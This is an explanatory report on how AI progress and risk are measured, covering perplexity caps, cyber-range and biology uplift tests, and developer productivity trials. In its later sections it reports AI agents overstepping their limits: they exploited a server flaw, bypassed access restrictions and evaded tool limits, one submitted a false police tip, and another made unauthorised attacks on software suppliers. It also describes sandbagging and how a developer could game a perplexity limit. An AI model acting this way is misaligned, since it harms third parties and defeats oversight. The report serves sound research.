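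On every metric except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. They started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times faster than the others. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the exact speed-up is uncertain. A separate Epoch AI analysis, which used only the best available score, found smaller speed-ups of 90% for ECI from April 2024 and 40% for METR's time horizon from October 2024.

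WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for these conditions. However, the record includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up.

The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. In these fields a program can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Choosing a research direction is such a task, so the result is weaker evidence about AI research automation than about coding.

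A chart of record scores also combines companies whose progress sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each developer separately and found that only OpenAI accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and its models then took the lead. Some observers credit the later change to AI coding agents helping to build new models. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't be the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. If so, each company sped up once, and neither speed-up is evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development.

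The index can't precisely measure the pace of progress over a few months. In Epoch AI's table, the highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 15 points a year. GPT-5's score is fixed by definition, but the uncertainty interval for GPT-5.4 Pro runs from about 156 to 161, so the true pace could have been from about 11 to 19 points a year.

### What a single score leaves out

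Two models can reach the same ECI if one improves greatly at mathematics alone and the other improves slightly at everything. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. A system built only to break into computer networks could therefore be dangerous even with a low score.

An index's results also depend on which benchmarks it includes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guessed that high-end mathematics has a large influence on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's in-house version contains more coding by agents. Todd would watch Anthropic's version more closely, because coding by agents matters more to AI research. Outsiders can't easily check the guess. Todd contrasted the two indices' results for Claude Mythos Preview, but a reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic data.

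An index built from average scores is also a poor measure of reliability. For example, two hypothetical models might each answer 97% of a test's questions correctly on a single try. The first makes mistakes at random, so it has an 86% chance of answering any given question correctly five times in a row. The second always fails the same 3% of questions and always gets the rest right, so a user who learns which questions to avoid can depend on it.

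How much reliability matters depends on the harm. Someone using AI to find a security hole can try many times and needs only one success, while a company using AI to watch other AI systems for sabotage needs it to be right almost every time.

### OpenAI's proposal: measure how well a model predicts text

Benchmarks saturate and someone has to write new ones, but measuring perplexity requires only a body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

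Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. In post-training, which now relies heavily on reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures the result of the first stage. The model reads text that it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token. The calculation uses the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next, over all N tokens in the text:

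loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options. Lower is better for both. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and OpenAI reports its results in that form.

Pachocki supports the measure by arguing that the many techniques used to build AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict or compress a very large body of data. (The two are equivalent, because text that a model can predict takes less space to store.) Pachocki therefore proposed common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

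OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, even though this helped competitors. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these losses are in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model, and a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 corresponds to about 50%.

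*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain with Tom Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to this record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

### How much the sevenfold figure means

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate is close to zero, and that rate averages over an uneven record. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08 within about a year. The score then changed little for almost three years, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026). The score began falling again with GPT-5.3.

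One explanation for this shape is catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, noted that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, which arrived around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw isn't certain that this is the cause but treats it as the default hypothesis. If so, an average over a longer period better reflects the underlying pace. From GPT-4 to the mathematics model, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.04 a year, which is twice the rate before 2026 rather than seven times that rate.

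A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also distort the figures. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Newer tokenizers usually put more text into each token, and longer tokens are harder to guess. An uncorrected change would therefore hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration.

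The philosopher Toby Ord raised another possibility, that recent models do better on this text only because they trained on more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against this. Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages and miscellaneous text for 19 models with downloadable weights, and the results on all three correlated strongly. OpenAI's models might behave differently, but code alone seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

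Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news story, reports that METR compared OpenAI's losses with ECI and with MCI, METR's own capability index, and that only the losses departed from their earlier trend. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better base model would not always become a proportionally better finished one. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports. Until there is a firmer explanation, the sevenfold figure is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but poor evidence that its finished models are improving seven times as fast.

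### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that loss would make a poor limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

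The main evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of ECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score on Epoch's scale rose by 22 points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while text-prediction loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable overall, so a limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a rough lower bound on its abilities but no upper bound.

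A cap could also change what developers do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) draws on Kaplan's reply to warn that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

The GPT-4o and o3 comparison may overstate the usual effect, because it comes from a period when OpenAI was first applying reinforcement learning on a large scale. Ivanov estimated the effect across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A formula using only a model's loss and release date predicted ECI well (R² = 0.90). At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%) of the 13.3-point annual rise for the best open-weight models.

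Pretraining accounts for about half the progress of these models, so loss is well worth publishing, but even a perfectly enforced cap would not affect the other half. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models. The result might well be too optimistic under a cap, since companies would move staff and computing power into post-training.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged: developers' figures are hard to compare, perplexity is only distantly related to tests that would prompt action, it misses advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make the figures comparable by testing every company's models on a shared dataset. They worry more about advances outside pretraining, because existing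 pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

They also explain how a company could cheat. A model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. A milder version would be enough to evade a limit. If a model with a loss of 0.76 learned to give the correct token a probability of one in a million in one of every hundred places, each of those tokens would contribute 13.8 to the total, and the average loss would rise to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's. Auditors who could read the training code and retrain the model would probably catch such a crude trick, but a change of tokenizer or training objective might be harder to judge.

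The other drawback Larsen and colleagues see is that researchers would keep discovering better training methods during a pause, and these would accumulate unused. A company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, ideally with restrictions on that research too, because even a temporary and incomplete delay would provide extra time.

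Kaplan also supports coordination between developers, but with different measures. According to Faisal, Kaplan would use a capability score for the finished model, such as ECI, along with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. An ECI limit of 140 would have stopped o1 and o3, which a loss limit would have missed. But a capability score depends on elicitation and the choice of benchmarks, and developers can measure it only after post-training, whereas they can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends.

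## Dangerous-capability tests, and the distance from a test result to a risk

Dangerous-capability evaluations test directly for abilities that a capability index can miss, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. The cheapest are written exams, for example on virology. Others give an agent a computer system and a goal, such as obtaining a file it has no permission to read. In the most expensive kind, researchers give some people access to AI and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. Researchers call the difference "uplift".

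Companies use the results to decide how much protection a model needs. Their safety policies define capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach Critical in either of two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal. (The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic also cover the ability to do AI research.)

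No test score corresponds exactly to either description, so applying the threshold takes judgment. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. In August 2026, it concluded from early test results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a later model that it had not yet released. In response, it tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training.

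Under this rule, OpenAI takes precautions when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous. If it had required proof first, it could have carried on as before while it ran more tests. Anthropic took a similar approach to biology in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

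Success on a dangerous-capability test shows that a model can do the task. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take human experts 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The three successes matter despite the seven failures, because an attacker can also try ten times. A success can mislead if the model remembered a published solution or exploited a fault in the scoring, but testers can check for both.

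A model can fail a test for many reasons besides lack of ability, such as poor tools. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reported that a cheap harness (the software around a model that manages its tools and memory) then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Anyone who had stopped after the first round would have underestimated those other models.

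The model may also have run out of tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit.

A model may also fail a test because it got stuck on something unrelated to the ability in question. Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing sections, so AISI drew no firm conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment. A later version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The technology news site The Decoder notes that these simulations also can't show whether a model lacks hacking skill or merely loses track of a long plan. A model might also underperform on purpose, or its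 developer might make it do so, which is called sandbagging.

Chance matters too, because testers can afford few attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success each time. It will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so a tester who makes ten attempts will probably see no successes. An attacker who makes 100 attempts will almost certainly see at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%). If a model fails all of n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is:

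1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100.

A company can still make a reasonable case that a model is below a threshold by testing it on a task that is easier than causing the harm but necessary for it. If a model can't break into a weakly defended network, even with good tools and a generous budget, it is unlikely to break into a well-defended one. But this argument works only while the model fails, because passing the easier task doesn't show whether the model can do the harder one.

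If a model passes every test, the company can't show whether the model has crossed the threshold. It has to build a harder test or treat the model as though it had crossed. Building a harder test takes time, and the leading models may pass it soon after it is ready, as happened to AISI in 2026.

### AISI's network tests in 2026

AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, first with questions and later with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

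Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack chains together dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whole attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, was an easy target because it had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access to them. AISI also predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

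The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated AISI's test suite and departed so sharply from the earlier trend that forecasts became unreliable.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

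The designers of most ranges plant a series of weaknesses, so they know that a route exists. AISI planted none in Zero Energy, so nobody could be sure before the test that there was a way in. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the only model tested, its failures might have meant only that the network was secure. The two Astra models succeeded, which showed that a route existed and made Sol's failures better evidence of a difference in ability.

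AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the overall result, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs. The table sets them beside AISI's earlier results:

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
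| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, April | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate in these conditions is above about 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer model was nearly three times as fast and about 60% cheaper.

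In eight months, the best result went from success in 3 of 10 runs on a weakly defended network to success in every run on a hardened one. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". Evaluators can still use the test to compare models by time and cost, but they can no longer distinguish the strongest ones by whether they succeed.

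### How the test conditions affect the evidence

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do. This doesn't weaken the evidence about ability, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. The results apply more directly to someone who has stolen a model or found a way round its safeguards.

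The lack of active defenders is a larger gap. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a competent security team time to notice it and shut it out. The test can't show how often that would happen. Many small organisations have no such team, so the test is more realistic for them.

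Other conditions helped the models. Zorz reports that AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weak evidence that they could have got in from outside, but much better evidence about what they could do once inside. They still had to defeat the internal services, and AISI found that they ran their own experiments and built their own tools to do it.

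The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, forgotten equipment that builds up in a real company. The effect of these differences is harder to judge, because forgotten equipment gives an attacker more ways in, but cloud services would have required skills that the test didn't cover. The goal was also narrow. Gaining control of a research network is a large part of a serious attack, but it isn't the same as stealing the right data or shutting down a factory.

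The result is an underestimate. The models worked without human guidance, and AISI thinks that a human guide, better supporting software or a bigger budget could each have improved the results. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The test is strong evidence for an ability close to OpenAI's second description of Critical, which covers new attacks on well-protected targets from only a general goal. It is much weaker evidence for that ability against a live network with people defending it. AISI will need to make its tests harder again to find out, but some existing tests can still measure further progress. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, uses a suite of 226 challenges on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them and left 140 unsolved, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved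 34.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

A hacking agent works on a computer, so a simulated network can resemble a real one. Making a biological weapon requires people to handle living material, which most biology tests leave out.

AI helps novices a lot on tests taken at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The paper describes the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI often came close to or outperformed human experts. On one test with long written answers, AI made no clear difference.

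Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found far less in a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment.

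Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks: 4 of 77 in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, but with only nine finishers, the trial could not precisely estimate the size of any effect. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

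Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% to finish with it, but far fewer did. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to find a significant benefit therefore does not show that AI gave no benefit.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less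 weight than one planned in advance.

The contrast with the computer-based tests has several plausible causes. Laboratory work depends on manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Participants may also have used the models badly. For example, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, heavier users did no better at keeping cells alive. The two studies differ in their participants and tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure exactly how much of the models' benefit is lost when people move from computer-based tests to laboratory work.

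### Why the trial can't settle what newer models can do

The trial tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, particularly with genetic sequences. Developers can also connect a model to specialised biology software or laboratory equipment. Novices are likely to get better at using AI as they become more familiar with it.

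The trial was easier in some ways than an attacker's work would be. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one project from start to finish. The completion rates are therefore not estimates of how many novices could make a weapon.

Laboratory trials are more realistic than written tests, but slower. A written test can produce a result within days of a new model's release, whereas the leading models have usually changed by the time a laboratory trial is finished. The last session of this trial took place on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, so its newest evidence was almost six months old when it appeared.

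Anthropic has to judge each model before then. Its policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace rare experts, whose scarcity is the main limit on developing new weapons. Hong and colleagues' trial is relevant to CB-1 because it tested novices. It offers almost no evidence about CB-2, because a model that helps a beginner little might still be very useful to a trained biologist.

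In 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, though the company found this much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about its successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

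These judgments are expert opinions based on imperfect tests. An outsider who reads only that a model is "below CB-2" would miss how close Anthropic thinks the decision is.

### From ability to harm

Even a perfect measure of ability would not be a measure of risk. Suppose that criminals use two models to attack company networks. In tests, the stronger model succeeds in 90% of runs and the weaker one in 30%. Against real networks with active defenders, those rates fall to 10% and 3%. Safeguards stop 98% of attempts to misuse the stronger model. The weaker one has open weights, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's safeguards. Out of 1,000 attempts with each model, the expected number of successful attacks is:

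stronger model: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 2

weaker model: 1,000 × 1 × 0.03 = 30

In this invented example, the model with the lower test score can do 15 times as much damage. The result depends on the safeguards, the defenders and the number of attempts, which the capability score doesn't include.

The example also assumes that harm starts with someone who intends it. A model may do harmful things that nobody asked for, and how often it does so is separate from how capable it is. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of their own tools.

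Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. But they came up during ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most of them, Claude couldn't finish a task in the permitted way and found a workaround instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence.

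In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model submitted a police tip form claiming that it might have seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

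No dangerous-capability test would have flagged this, since almost any model can fill in a form. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the incidents. That is only partly reassuring because, as Anthropic acknowledges, people give AI ambiguous instructions every day. The report describes individual cases without showing how often such behaviour occurs, so we can't tell from it whether newer models behave better or worse. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious, but it doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs either.

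Some tests measure what a model tends to do, but their results depend heavily on the situations testers choose. In September 2026, AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised task. Both findings could be correct, because a model may follow rules more reliably on average and still break them more often in a particular situation, especially if it has become capable of an attack that earlier models couldn't manage.

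### Safeguards, defenders and scale

Safeguards determine how much of a model's ability reaches people who would misuse it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so most of its biological knowledge was out of reach for ordinary users, including legitimate researchers. OpenAI reports that in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, even though Astra is better at hacking than Sol.

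However, it is hard to tell from a refusal rate how much protection the refusals provide. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time. But attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so the true figure could be much lower. It could also be higher for a skilled attacker who learns from each refusal.

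A developer's safeguards also don't stop people from using a different model. In early 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tests, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025. If that gap held, safeguards on a closed model would delay wide access to its abilities by about half a year. AISI cautioned that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

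Defences change over time, even when the model stays the same. A flaw that an AI can exploit today is useless once everyone has installed the update that fixes it. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and both AISI and OpenAI hope they will. The danger from a given level of hacking ability may therefore be greatest soon after models reach it, before defenders catch up. A test on a fixed network can't measure this change, because the network's defences don't improve.

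Finally, tests usually leave out scale. They report how one agent, or a small team of agents, performs with a fixed budget, but a company with a large data centre can run thousands of copies at once. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they ran for a combined 880,000 hours, or about a century. A score based on ten runs of a single agent would give little idea of what such a group could do.

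Scale also matters to attackers with less money. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 similar attempts. An attacker could spread them across thousands of networks and wouldn't need to succeed often. Running more copies helps with some work more than others. Thousands of agents can search different programs for flaws at the same time, but they can't make cells in a laboratory grow faster.

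## Trials with people and tasks that need judgment

In nearly all the tests behind time horizons, capability indices and cyber ranges, a program can check the result, but much of research depends on judgment. Someone who chooses a question to study, or decides that a surprising result is a mistake, may not learn for months whether the choice was good. The usual metrics are a fair guide to AI research automation only if models that score well on checkable tasks also do this kind of work well. Researchers have tested this by timing people who work with AI and by giving models tasks that only experts can grade.

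### The 2025 developer trial

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster at their own jobs (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. They put the finished work through the project's normal review and reported their hours, including time spent on changes the reviewer asked for.

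Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or submitted changes and found gains of 14 to 51%. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for example by writing wordier code or splitting one change into three. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having the developers define each task before the coin flip.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning 38%.

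The slowdown is odd because developers who were allowed to use AI could also ignore it. If they had used it only when it saved time, they would have been no slower. They must often have misjudged when it would help, or accepted slower work for another reason, such as that it took less effort. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or unclear evidence on the rest. They cautioned against applying the result elsewhere, since these developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects had strict standards.

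Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the 19% figure is out of date. The finding about self-reports is less dated. People can use a tool in their daily work and still be wrong about whether it speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason for caution about any figure based on employees' own estimates.

### Why METR couldn't simply repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that AI now cut task times by 18% for the returning developers (from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much developers' speed-up had grown since early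 2025.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

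In an invented example, a developer has six tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and four that each take 10 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If she submits only the first six to the trial, the measured time saving is 10%. Across all ten, it would be 64%, with AI cutting the total from 52 hours to 18.8. METR thinks its trial missed only a minority of developers and tasks, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

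Time had also become hard to measure. A developer might spend 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do something else during the three hours it runs. Either figure could count as the time the task took. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

These problems will get worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design, in which every participant tried to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Because they all had the same task, participants could not hold any back. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI.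 It counted only active human time, up to eight hours. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

This pilot is direct evidence that a newer model helps people more with a real AI engineering task. But it covers only one task, and because it compares two models with each other, it can't show how much either helps compared with working unaided. The participants also had a goal that could be checked with a clock, so the pilot doesn't show whether AI helps as much with deciding what to work on.

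### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

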